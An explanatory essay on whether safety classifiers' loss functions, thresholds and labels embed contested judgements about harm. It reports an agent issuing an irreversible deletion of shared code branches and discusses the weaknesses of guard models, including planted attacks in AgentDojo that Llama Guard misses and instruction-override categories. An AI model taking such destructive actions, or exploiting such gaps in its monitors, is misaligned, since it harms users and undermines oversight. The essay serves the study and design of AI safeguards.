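# Value judgements about harm in the loss functions of AI safety classifiers

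## What a safety classifier is and what its loss function does

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores content or actions for harm, so that a larger system can block, flag or allow them. Developers usually train one on examples with known answers by minimising a loss function, which is a formula that assigns a penalty to each combination of prediction and correct answer. People disagree about which harms count and how much weight each should get, so it is unclear whether an engineer can choose that formula on technical grounds alone.

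Content classifiers score text, images or other material going into or coming out of an AI system. When someone asks a chatbot how to kill a mosquito, a content classifier scores the question before the chatbot answers. The question is harmless, but the word "kill" also appears in harmful requests. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen classifiers on harmless prompts of this sort, and the share that each classifier correctly passed ranged from 28% to 98%.

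Action classifiers assess a step that an AI agent or robot is about to take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks a coding agent's commands. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The classifier should block that command, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. In August 2026, Anthropic made this classifier the default for new sessions on several paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while paid human testers caught 13.6% of them.

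A classifier built to judge content may not work on actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that when Llama Guard, Meta's family of content classifiers, is given a command to erase a computer's whole file system, its verdict will depend on the surrounding text rather than on the command's irreversible effects. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flags 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocks 9% of harmless cases. It flags only 54% of the attacks planted in AgentDojo, a test suite for tool-using agents, with a similar rate of wrongful blocks.

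Anthropic's action classifier is a general language model working from a written prompt. Other developers train theirs on labelled actions. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), for example, describes a small language model fine-tuned on 273 examples marked "block" or "allow". A loss function directly shapes the decisions of a classifier trained this way. In Anthropic's system, an instruction to "err on the side of blocking" similarly shapes decisions in the first of two stages.

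### From a request to a decision

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It is a probe, a small model whose input is the internal activations of the large model it monitors. Suppose a user asks Gemini how hackers exploited a software flaw to break into the company Equifax in 2017. Gemini splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at a middle layer, computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activation. The probe combines these lists into a single number, which a sigmoid function converts to a score, p, between 0 and 1. If p is above a threshold, the system can step in instead of letting Gemini continue its reply.

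If the probe gives the question a score of 0.03, the classifier allows it at a threshold of 0.5 but blocks it at a threshold of 0.01.

Classifiers made from whole language models compute their scores differently. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that the usual method is to instruct the model to answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The developer then takes the model's raw output values for those two words and rescales them into two probabilities that add up to one.

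A classifier's decision counts as right if it matches the item's label, which is the answer that someone recorded as correct. Cybersecurity experts labelled questions like the Equifax one harmless in DeepMind's data, so stopping it would be a false alarm. The opposite error, passing an item labelled harmful, is a miss.

The number of errors of each kind a system makes depends on the base rate, the share of items that are harmful. Anthropic measured false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and misses on 17% of 52 real dangerous ones. The 17% is rough because the sample is small. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, those rates would produce about 400 false alarms and 17 misses in every 100,000 actions. If one in ten were dangerous, they would produce 360 false alarms and 1,700 misses.

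A classifier's scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that three in ten of the items scored 0.3 carry the harmful label. Calibration is measured against the labels, so a perfectly calibrated classifier reflects whatever the labellers decided. Liu and colleagues measured calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. All nine classifiers they tested in 2024 had average gaps above ten percentage points, and several made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Lek and colleagues, using a different mix of test sets, reduced the average gap to 8.75 points with a new design, compared with 13.84 for Qwen3Guard, a strong recent competitor. The raw scores of current classifiers therefore seem to be rough probabilities at best.

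### Binary cross-entropy

Both DeepMind's probe and the classifier in *Safety Reconstructed* learn by minimising binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for two-way classification. Let y be 1 for an item labelled harmful and 0 for one labelled harmless. With natural logarithms, the penalty on a single item is:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

One of the two terms is always zero. For a harmful item only the first remains, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of −log 0.9, about 0.105. A score of 0.1 gives −log 0.1, about 2.303, which is roughly 22 times as large. At a score of 0.01 the penalty reaches 4.605, and it grows without limit as the score approaches zero. Training adds up the penalties over all the examples and adjusts the model to reduce the total, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the adjustments.

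Cross-entropy treats the two labels alike. A harmless item scored 0.9 incurs a loss of 2.303, the same as a harmful item scored 0.1. The formula has no term for the item's content, so an insult and a recipe for a nerve agent incur the same loss if they have the same label and score. Cross-entropy is also a strictly proper loss, meaning its expected value is lowest only when the model reports the true probability, which is a reason for choosing it that is unrelated to harm.

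### Loss, metric and cost

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the loss, which training minimises; the metric, which developers use to compare finished models; and the harm that the system's errors do to people once it is in use. In practice, a model can improve on one without improving on the others. Developers care about the harm, but they use the loss and the metric as stand-ins because a computer can calculate them from labelled data.

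*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes loss functions as abstract measures of the distance between true and predicted values, not of outcomes such as loss of life. For its August 2026 study, Anthropic had a model grade the severity of agents' actions in flagged coding sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Plain cross-entropy on a yes-or-no label would give equal weight to a missed 7 and a missed 10.

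Kramár and colleagues trained DeepMind's probe with plain cross-entropy, but chose its threshold and ranked it against rivals using a weighted average of error rates whose weights don't appear in the training loss. The weights are 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for miss rates, and 2 for false-alarm rates on harmless security questions.

A classifier's ranking also depends on the metric. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, the largest Qwen3Guard model came first on a metric that averages over all possible thresholds, scoring 94.06 out of 100 to their own model's 92.66. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, their model led by 84.91 to 82.75 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that get flagged). The largest ShieldGemma model had an F1 of only 35.65, near the bottom of the table, but it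 passed 98% of the harmless prompts that contained alarming words. A company that cared most about avoiding false alarms could reasonably prefer it. Choosing a metric is therefore partly a judgement about which errors matter.

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives a hypothetical medical example of the same separation, in which an engineer builds a system that gives advice on X-rays that may show pneumonia. The engineer chooses both the loss function and how to turn the trained model's output into advice. The two choices must together produce advice that serves the human objective, and a low loss does not guarantee that they do.

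### The threshold that minimises cost

Once someone has put numbers on the two kinds of error, and provided that the score is calibrated, arithmetic fixes the threshold. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. An item has probability p of being harmful. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × c_FP. Allowing it is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost of allowing is p × c_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

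(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. If they are equally bad, it is 0.5. The Equifax question scored 0.03, so its break-even ratio is 0.97/0.03, or about 32. Anyone who thinks a miss is more than 32 times as bad as a false alarm should block the question, and otherwise answer it.

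Elkan (2001) gives the general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and stresses that the costs need not be money and could be wasted time or the severity of an illness. Multiplying both costs by the same positive number leaves the threshold unchanged, so the threshold depends only on the cost ratio, which is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Setting the cost of correct decisions to zero is only a convenience, since c_FP can stand for how much worse it is to block a harmless item than to allow it. If false alarms have zero cost, the threshold falls to zero and the system blocks everything with any chance of being harmful.

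A high cost ratio means blocking many items that are probably fine. Elkan gives the example of a bank that rationally declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Anthropic made this kind of choice when it released its model Claude Fable 5. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were likely benign, and accepted that this would frustrate users.

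The calibration condition matters because a change in the base rate is enough to break it. Lek and colleagues trained on 40,000 examples, half of them harmful, and real traffic may contain a very different proportion. Elkan proved how a probability should change when the base rate changes but the harmful and harmless items are otherwise the same as before. The item's new odds of being harmful are its old odds multiplied by the odds of harm in the new population and divided by the odds of harm in the old one. If a classifier calibrated on a half-harmful population gives an item a score of 0.9, the item's odds are 9 to 1. In a population where one item in 1,000 is harmful, those odds fall to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. That is just under the 0.01 threshold, so even a person who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should let the item through.

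### The question

Can an engineer choose a safety classifier's loss function on technical grounds alone, without building in a contested value judgement about harm? The answer depends heavily on what three of those terms mean.

Technical grounds are reasons of accuracy, statistics, optimisation or computing power that do not depend on a view of how bad a harm is. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) mentions the computing power needed to minimise a given loss, and the loss's possible effect on how well a model handles unseen data or changes in its environment. It also mentions penalising harmful errors in safety-oriented systems, but this is not a technical ground, because someone has to decide which errors are harmful and how harmful they are.

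A value judgement is contested when informed people agree on the facts but disagree about what is bad, or how bad it is. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a loss function depends on whose perspective the objective reflects. In lending, according to *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), the typical loss function fits the lender's perspective but not the others. With AI systems, a security researcher whose work keeps getting blocked and a hospital that has suffered a cyberattack could accept the same error rates and still disagree sharply about how bad false positives and false negatives are.

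A loss function embeds a value judgement, whatever the engineer intended, if someone with the same data and the same facts but a different view of the harms would have reason to choose a different one. The same test applies to a threshold. An engineer who weights every error equally and blocks whatever scores above 0.5 has still chosen a weighting, with a cost ratio of one, which treats a miss as being as bad as a false alarm. Elkan observes that standard learning algorithms implicitly decide at 0.5 because they are designed to maximise accuracy. Lek and colleagues defend 0.5 as the standard choice for comparing many models, since developers often do not know the base rate they will face. Those are sensible reasons for a benchmark, but they have no bearing on whether the two errors are equally bad.

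The weighting of errors can be even harder to see when it is combined with the base rate. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that base rates and the weights on errors affect the minimisation of expected loss only through one combined ratio. If harmful items become half as common relative to harmless ones while a miss becomes twice as bad, the problem stays the same. An engineer who adjusts the mix of training examples for what look like statistical reasons may therefore also be changing how heavily a miss counts.

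A judgement about harm can enter through the labels, which define what counts as harmful; through weights that make some examples count more in training; through the shape of the loss, meaning how steeply the penalty rises as a score moves away from the label; or through the threshold. Most common losses are symmetrical between the two classes, and *All your loss are belong to Bayes* (2020) cites work in criminology that implies such losses are poorly suited to sensitive fields. Philosophers of science were debating a more general form of the problem long before safety classifiers existed. They called it inductive risk, meaning the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one.

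## The argument that error costs cannot be set without values

Philosophers who had seen the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s wanted to keep science above them. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* how they separated the context of discovery, where scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, where they test them. Values could affect discovery, but justification had to rest on reason and evidence alone.

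According to the argument from inductive risk, justification needs values too. C. West Churchman gave an early version in 1948, and Richard Rudner gave the best-known one in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). In numbered steps, it goes as follows:

1. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain.
2. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
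3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to accept the hypothesis if it is false, or to reject it if it is true.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.
5. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
6. So scientists have to make ethical judgements as part of their job.

Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), quotes Rudner's central passage, which concludes that how sure we need to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". Adapting one of Rudner's examples, she imagines one team of engineers designing a buckle for seat belts and another designing one for trouser belts. Even if both have equally good evidence that their buckle works, the trouser-belt team could reasonably start production while the seat-belt team kept testing, because a broken seat belt can kill someone. Even an unbiased, careful engineer has to stop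 testing at some point, and she cannot establish from statistics alone that 99% confidence is enough for a seat belt.

Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier steps in research, such as choosing methods and interpreting data. As Johnson explains, Douglas also stresses that the public treats scientists as authorities, so a scientist's mistake can mislead many people. Johnson thinks this applies at least as strongly to machine learning, because one program can affect far more people than one scientist can.

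### Replies from Jeffrey and Levi

Richard Jeffrey attacked the premise that accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. In *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956), he considered a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor has to decide whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a monkey. Suppose the evidence makes it 99% probable that the vaccine is free from active virus. The vet might go ahead while the doctor refuses, and both could be right. A scientist who accepted or rejected the hypothesis would serve one of them badly. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each combine it with their own view of how bad a mistake would be.

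Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. Johnson cites Daniel Steel's 2015 objection that working scientists are not ideal reasoners with ready-made probabilities, and that a complex statistical analysis involves choices, such as which type of probability distribution to use. She suggests that computer programs may come closer to the ideal than people do, though she leaves the question open. The classifiers that Liu and colleagues measured were poorly calibrated and fell short of that ideal.

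Philosophers disagree about whether Jeffrey endorsed the reply. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), notes that most readers have taken it as his considered view. But Harvard and Winsberg pointed out in 2022 that Jeffrey described it only as the view we "seem to have been driven to" if scientists do not accept or reject hypotheses, and that he thought it had "great difficulties". Jeffrey worried that it presupposes a satisfactory theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses. Sterkenburg adds that people who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief face a practical difficulty, because even someone who has such a belief must still build a model that produces the right number.

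Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) that scientists accept hypotheses, but held that anyone who becomes a scientist takes on shared standards of inference, or canons. These standards settle how much evidence is enough, so scientists need not consult their own ethics. Machine learning also has shared standards. Ratti notes in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* that professional norms narrow the acceptable choices of parameters, algorithms and performance measures. Blocking everything that scores above 0.5 is one such convention. It spares the individual engineer a judgement, but people the classifier affects can still ask why the profession treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm.

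### The argument applied to machine learning

Johnson gives the example of a program that recognises human shapes in images. If it switches on the lights in an office, she thinks 70% accuracy would be inconvenient but acceptable. If it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians, she thinks its engineers should demand near perfection.

COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a harder case. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than seven thousand uses of it and found that it falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Some critics concluded that this error was bad enough to require more confidence before labelling anyone high-risk, or to rule out such labels altogether. Supporters replied that judges without the program would probably make more biased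 decisions. Johnson observes that both sides were appealing to the risks of error, as one would expect from Rudner's argument.

COMPAS's developer could also make Jeffrey's reply, that the program only reports a score and judges decide what to do with it. Judges might use the same score to decide who gets bail or who gets help to avoid reoffending, and mistakes in those two decisions have different consequences. Johnson answers that such scores influence judges whatever the developer intended. She also points out that most machine-learning programs go beyond reporting probabilities and automatically sort new cases into categories.

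These examples concern how good a finished program must be. Koray Karaca argued in 2021 that social values enter earlier, while the model is still learning. According to Sterkenburg, Karaca thinks they enter binary classifiers mainly through cost-sensitive optimisation, training with different costs for different kinds of error. Two companies could train the same model on the same data and end up with different classifiers because one considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm and the other a hundred times as bad, and the data do not determine which ratio to use.

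Karaca makes an exception for training that treats all errors alike, which he thinks aims only at predictive accuracy. But accuracy is a strange goal for a safety classifier. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Anthropic's action classifier would then make about 417 errors in every 100,000 actions. A system that allowed everything would be more accurate, with only 100 errors, all of them misses. Using the classifier prevents 83 misses but adds 400 false alarms. Even if it costs nothing to run, it is worth using only for someone who thinks a miss is at least 4.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

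Biddle published a wider map of where developers make trade-offs that reflect values in 2022, with systems like COMPAS in mind. It has six stages:

- framing the problem
- choosing data and deciding what the model should be able to do
- designing for accuracy and explainability
- choosing a conception of fairness
- choosing what the model outputs
- deciding how open to be about the system in use

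Sterkenburg notes that Biddle does not discuss the loss function, even though it is closely tied to the choice of outputs. For example, a model that outputs probabilities needs a different kind of scoring from one that outputs only yes or no. He also finds that Biddle uses "algorithm" for both the procedure that learns from data and the resulting model. The ambiguity matters because a loss function is part of the learning procedure, whereas a decision threshold applies to the finished model. Rudner's argument most directly concerns the threshold, where someone decides how much evidence is enough. Extending it to the loss function takes a further step, such as Karaca's point about training with unequal costs.

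### Arguments from underdetermination

Johnson and Ravit Dotan each make the more ambitious argument that learning algorithms are value-laden even apart from the consequences of their errors. It starts from underdetermination, the fact that any finite body of evidence fits many hypotheses. Two models can fit every label in a training set and still classify the next prompt differently. Something other than the data has to narrow the choice, and Johnson borrows the phrase "canons of inference" for whatever does this. Ratti applies the phrase to any choice that constrains the final model, including small technical decisions about preparing the data.

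Johnson, drawing on Helen Longino's work, argues that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from social values. Epistemic values are features of a theory that help in finding the truth, and Thomas Kuhn's list of them includes accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, fruitfulness and simplicity. Many philosophers of science have hoped that scientists could rely on these values alone.

Part of Johnson's argument is that anyone who chooses between Kuhn's list and Longino's alternative has to justify the choice, and she thinks the justification will appeal to social aims. Kuhn's list favours theories that are consistent with accepted ones, while Longino's favours novelty, because some accepted theories have helped to sustain the oppression of women.

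She also argues that an epistemic value, such as simplicity, can take on social values from the context in which it is used. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 after trials that did not account for average differences in metabolism between men and women. Recommending the same dose for everyone was simpler, but about twenty years later researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose.

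Johnson considers the loss function a straightforward example of this absorption. She argues that a loss function should approximate the real loss from a wrong prediction, but that real losses have many dimensions, and a function that tracks them incorporates the values that go with them. This is plausible for a loss function designed to track harm, but less so for cross-entropy. A developer can train with cross-entropy and weigh the errors later, as Kramár and colleagues did, without claiming that its penalties approximate the harm those errors cause.

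Dotan argued in 2021 from the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results about learning. In the version that Sterkenburg prefers, for any learning algorithm there are possible sources of data on which it will very probably do badly. He reconstructs her argument in three steps:

1. Predictive accuracy cannot decide between hypotheses unless we make assumptions about the problem.
2. Other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, can fill the gap only if we can justify them without relying on accuracy.
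3. Non-epistemic values are therefore natural candidates for filling it.

Dotan sees an advantage in starting from a theorem, because a theorem does not depend on the history or politics of a particular case.

### Sterkenburg's critique

Sterkenburg thinks both arguments reach their conclusions too quickly. He wants to show that engineers also have epistemic reasons for their choices, that is, reasons related to finding the truth, though he does not believe that machine learning is value-free.

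Sterkenburg distinguishes general learning rules from the assumptions that engineers combine with them. One basic rule, empirical risk minimisation, is to pick the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data from a set of candidates. Learning theorists have proved that if the set is simple enough and the training sample is large enough, this rule will very probably pick a classifier almost as good as the best one in the set. The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from a single source but nothing about their content, so it applies to classifiers for spam and for nerve agents. He argues that engineers can rely on such proofs whatever the political setting, because theorists developed them to explain accurate classification in general.

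The choice of candidates does require assumptions about the world. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits from American mail. They designed it on the assumption that if detecting a feature is useful in one part of an image, it is probably useful in other parts too. Their reason was epistemic, because they believed this was true of images and would help the network read new digits correctly.

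Sterkenburg answers Dotan that the no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs assumptions, but an engineer can choose assumptions because they seem true of the problem at hand. He also does not think that choices must rest on social values wherever epistemic justification runs out. Johnson connects her argument to the philosopher David Hume, who found no way to justify the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg replies that if Hume was right, social values cannot justify that assumption either.

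On this view, choosing a loss function is part of stating the problem, which means first specifying what the model should output and what counts as doing well. Underdetermination arises only afterwards, when the model has to generalise from the data. Sterkenburg also treats fairness criteria as part of the goal, whereas Johnson treats them as canons of inference. If Sterkenburg is right, underdetermination does not show that loss functions contain values, because the loss does not bridge the gap between data and conclusion. But the loss is still hardly value-free, since deciding what counts as doing well seems a more natural place for values than the mathematics of generalisation.

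Sterkenburg then adds the qualification that stating a problem and solving it are hard to separate in real systems. The obvious goal for a digit reader is to misread as few digits as possible. The matching loss is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. LeCun's team could not train on it, because their method adjusts the network in small steps and needs a loss that changes gradually, so they used the average squared error. A safety classifier would have the same problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the score p of a harmful prompt rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The 0/1 loss stays at 1, so training gets no signal that the model has improved, while the squared error, (1 − p)², falls from 0.36 to about 0.30.

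Squared error was a workable substitute, but nothing about truth or evidence required it. Sterkenburg calls such choices "epistemically unforced", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Wendy Parker. He thinks choosing the 0/1 loss is unforced too, contrary to Karaca's view that treating errors alike merely serves accuracy. Sterkenburg grants, however, that this choice may not involve clearly social values.

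He leaves open whether practical considerations such as computing cost belong with ethical and social values. Henschen (2021) separates the two, while Brown (2024) considers practical considerations no less problematic than other non-epistemic values. The separation makes sense for a question about contested harms. An engineer who picks squared error because it is easy to optimise has a technical reason, but the choice can still affect which mistakes the model learns to avoid. When the score of a harmful item drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the cross-entropy penalty doubles, whereas the squared error rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. Someone who especially fears that the model will confidently score harmful items as safe might therefore object to squared error, and convenience alone would not be enough to answer that objection.

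None of this refutes Rudner's argument from inductive risk. Sterkenburg sets that argument aside and notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest of its kind.

### What it means to embed a value

People who say that a loss function embeds values can mean at least four different things. Ward distinguished them for scientific choices in 2021, and Sterkenburg applies her scheme to engineering:

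- **Values as causes.** A company builds a classifier for cyberattacks because it wants to prevent crime.
- **Values as effects.** The classifier raises a false alarm and interrupts a researcher's work, which the researcher cares about.
- **Values as motivating reasons.** These are the reasons that actually move someone to make a choice.
- **Values as justifying reasons.** These are the reasons that support the claim that someone ought to make it.

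Ward illustrates the last two with a politician who owns a nursing-home company and votes to expand health benefits for elderly people. He does it for the money, but he can justify the vote by pointing to deficiencies in health care.

People always build safety classifiers for some purpose, and the classifiers' errors affect people by definition, so claims about these causes and effects are close to trivial. Because they are equally true of the decision to buy more computers, they can't show that a loss function embeds a judgement about harm in a way that the rest of the project does not.

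The substantial claim is that justifying a loss function requires a judgement about harm, whatever the engineer had in mind. An engineer might use a cost ratio of 99 because her manager told her to, without thinking about harm. But to justify the ratio as a statement of costs, she would have to claim that a miss is about 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and someone with a different view of the harms would have reason to reject that claim. By contrast, she can justify the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment the model makes at each step of training, by showing that training reaches a low loss quickly. Someone who worries more about misses has no reason to object to that.

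### The premises tested on a safety classifier

The premise that evidence never brings certainty holds for safety classifiers, but it matters less for some items than for others. Someone who sets the cost ratio at 9 will block items whose probability of harm is above 0.1, and someone who sets it at 99 will block those above 0.01. They disagree only about items between those two thresholds, such as the question about the Equifax break-in, which scored 0.03. If a classifier is good enough that few items fall in that range, their disagreement about values will change few decisions.

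Jeffrey's objection is hard to apply to a safety classifier. A scientist can report a probability and leave the decision to someone else, but a system that includes a safety classifier has to do something with each item. If it waits for better evidence while the chatbot answers, it has allowed the item. It could send the item to a human reviewer, but that takes time and money, so someone still has to decide which items are worth reviewing. It makes no difference whether the classifier has beliefs or accepts anything in the way a scientist does, because the system's designers decide in advance how much evidence is enough, and their decision applies to every item.

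Jeffrey's reply is stronger when one organisation produces the scores and another acts on them. A developer could release a classifier that outputs probabilities and let each customer choose a threshold, much as Jeffrey's scientist gives probabilities to both the doctor and the vet. A developer who releases only a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" has already decided for every customer how much certainty is enough. Whether training can produce probabilities without a judgement about harm is partly a mathematical question.

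In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She does so in part by generalising his assumption about the form in which they must report their results.

The seriousness of a mistake does seem to be an ethical question, but that does not show that the answer is contested. Almost everyone would agree that hitting a pedestrian is worse than leaving an office dark. With safety classifiers, people often agree on which error is worse but disagree about how much worse. Anyone who wants to use Anthropic's classifier in the example has to put the cost ratio at about five or more, but a hospital might choose 500 and a security researcher 10. Rudner's argument shows that someone has to pick a number, but it does not provide a way to choose between 10 and 500.

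Rudner also assumes that whether a mistake has occurred is a matter of fact. A vaccine either contains active virus or does not, whatever anyone thinks about the value of a child's life. When a content classifier treats a prompt as harmful, no laboratory test can show whether it was right. Its output can only be checked against a label, so someone has to decide what "harmful" means before anyone can ask how bad a miss would be.

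## Which harms the labels count, and whose judgement fixes them

A loss function only measures how far a classifier's score is from a label. If the people who wrote the labelling policy left out a kind of harm, a classifier can let every instance of it through without increasing its loss.

Training may even teach the classifier to ignore that harm. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI systems, publishes a benchmark called AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how well they avoid hazardous responses. Its definition of hate, given in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers responses that demean or dehumanise people for sensitive personal characteristics, but not for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. If a developer trains a classifier on labels that follow this definition, an example that describes a political party's supporters as vermin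 will have the label 0. If the classifier gives that example a high score, the penalty is large, and training will lower the score. Someone who thinks that dehumanising political opponents is a serious harm would object to the label, not to how the penalty is calculated.

Raters are not supposed to fix such omissions. MLCommons instructs its raters to apply the policy whatever their personal views. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it leaves the judgement about harm to whoever wrote the policy. For AILuminate, that was a working group that chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers. The group wanted a minimum standard that developers in every region could accept, and it expected some developers to be stricter.

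### Three policies compared

AILuminate has twelve hazard categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen for Llama Guard 3. According to NVIDIA, which hosts the later Llama Guard 4, Meta based its list on the MLCommons one and added a category for abuse of tools that run code. Meta also gives elections their own category, whereas AILuminate puts them under specialised advice.

Alibaba's Qwen team wrote a different list for its own classifier, Qwen3Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives nine categories, one of which covers only attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Many of the others overlap with AILuminate's, including violence, self-harm, privacy and copyright, but the two policies would give some items opposite labels:

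| Content | AILuminate | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Insults about someone's job | Acceptable | Harmful, as an "unethical act" |
| Deliberate falsehoods about history | Harmful only if they defame a living person | Harmful if they could deceive the public |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | Harmful without a disclaimer | No category |
| Sexual material | Harmful if pornographic or part of an erotic chat | Harmful if it contains any sexual description of individuals |
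| Violent scenes in fiction | Acceptable | Violence category includes "depictions of violence" |

AILuminate's rule on advice shows that a label can be a poor measure of the harm that motivates it. Raters check whether a response gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. They therefore pass dangerous medical advice that includes a disclaimer and mark sound advice without one as a violation. The practical advantage is that raters need no medical training to apply the rule.

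Differences between policies greatly affect measured performance. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which a customer can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On prompts from ToxicChat, a public test set, the largest model had an F1 of 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, another test set, it had 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The more accurate mode depends on the test set because the two sets use different boundaries between safe and unsafe. The Qwen team's headline average of 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each test set, so a customer could match it only by knowing in advance which policy was right.

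Llama Guard 3 did much worse on a test from a different tradition. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested classifiers on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments, each labelled with the share of raters who called it toxic. On a sample of 435 comments, Llama Guard 3 had a 57% chance of scoring a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, compared with 50% for guessing. Two specialised toxicity models whose training data included the same collection reached 95% and 97%. This overlap gave them an unfair advantage, but Yadav attributes the gap to developers tuning guard models to flag clear policy violations, when most of these comments are merely unpleasant to some degree.

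Customers of Llama Guard can partly control what counts as harm by rewriting its category descriptions, but they can only describe harms they have thought of. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images for bias, sexual content and violence, and invited them to add comments. The 5,372 comments often raised other concerns. People mentioned fear more than any other emotion, sometimes about images they had not marked as harmful. Distorted faces and a picture of a child hanging off a rail disturbed them. A classifier trained only on the boxes they ticked would not learn about these concerns.

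Some policies also set a default for doubtful cases. AILuminate's raters should generally mark ambiguous material as benign, and send an item for further review if they still cannot decide. This default amounts to a judgement that wrongly condemning a response is worse than wrongly excusing it, and it shapes the labels before anyone chooses a cost ratio.

### How a split vote enters the loss

Suppose ten people rate a prompt and three call it harmful. Many developers would take a majority vote, which makes the label 0 and discards the three dissenting ratings before training starts. The penalty for a score p is then −log(1 − p), which is 0.357 at p = 0.3 and 0.010 at p = 0.01, so training pushes the score towards 0.

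The developer could instead keep all ten ratings and average the penalty over them. Three contribute −log p and seven contribute −log(1 − p), so the average is:

L = −[0.3 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p)]

A single soft label of 0.3 gives the same formula. The slope of L is −0.3/p + 0.7/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0.3. The loss is at its minimum there, 0.611. At a score of 0.01, which gave almost no loss under the majority vote, the loss is 1.389.

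If the threshold is 0.2, the second model blocks the prompt and the first allows it, even though both developers used the same ten ratings, threshold and strictly proper loss. The models differ because the first estimates the chance that most raters would call a prompt harmful, and the second estimates the chance that one randomly chosen rater would. A strictly proper loss rewards an accurate estimate of either quantity, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

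Majority voting also makes a classifier's score depend on how many raters the developer hires. If each prompt in a large group has a 30% chance of offending any given rater, independently of the other raters, the majority will call 21.6% of the prompts harmful with three raters per prompt and 16.3% with five. A classifier that fits these labels well but cannot tell the prompts apart will give them all a score of about 0.216 or 0.163. At a threshold of 0.2, it will block the whole group with three raters and allow it with five, so a change that looks purely technical reverses the decision. A model trained on soft labels would score the group at about 0.3 either way.

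### A share of raters is not the probability of a fact

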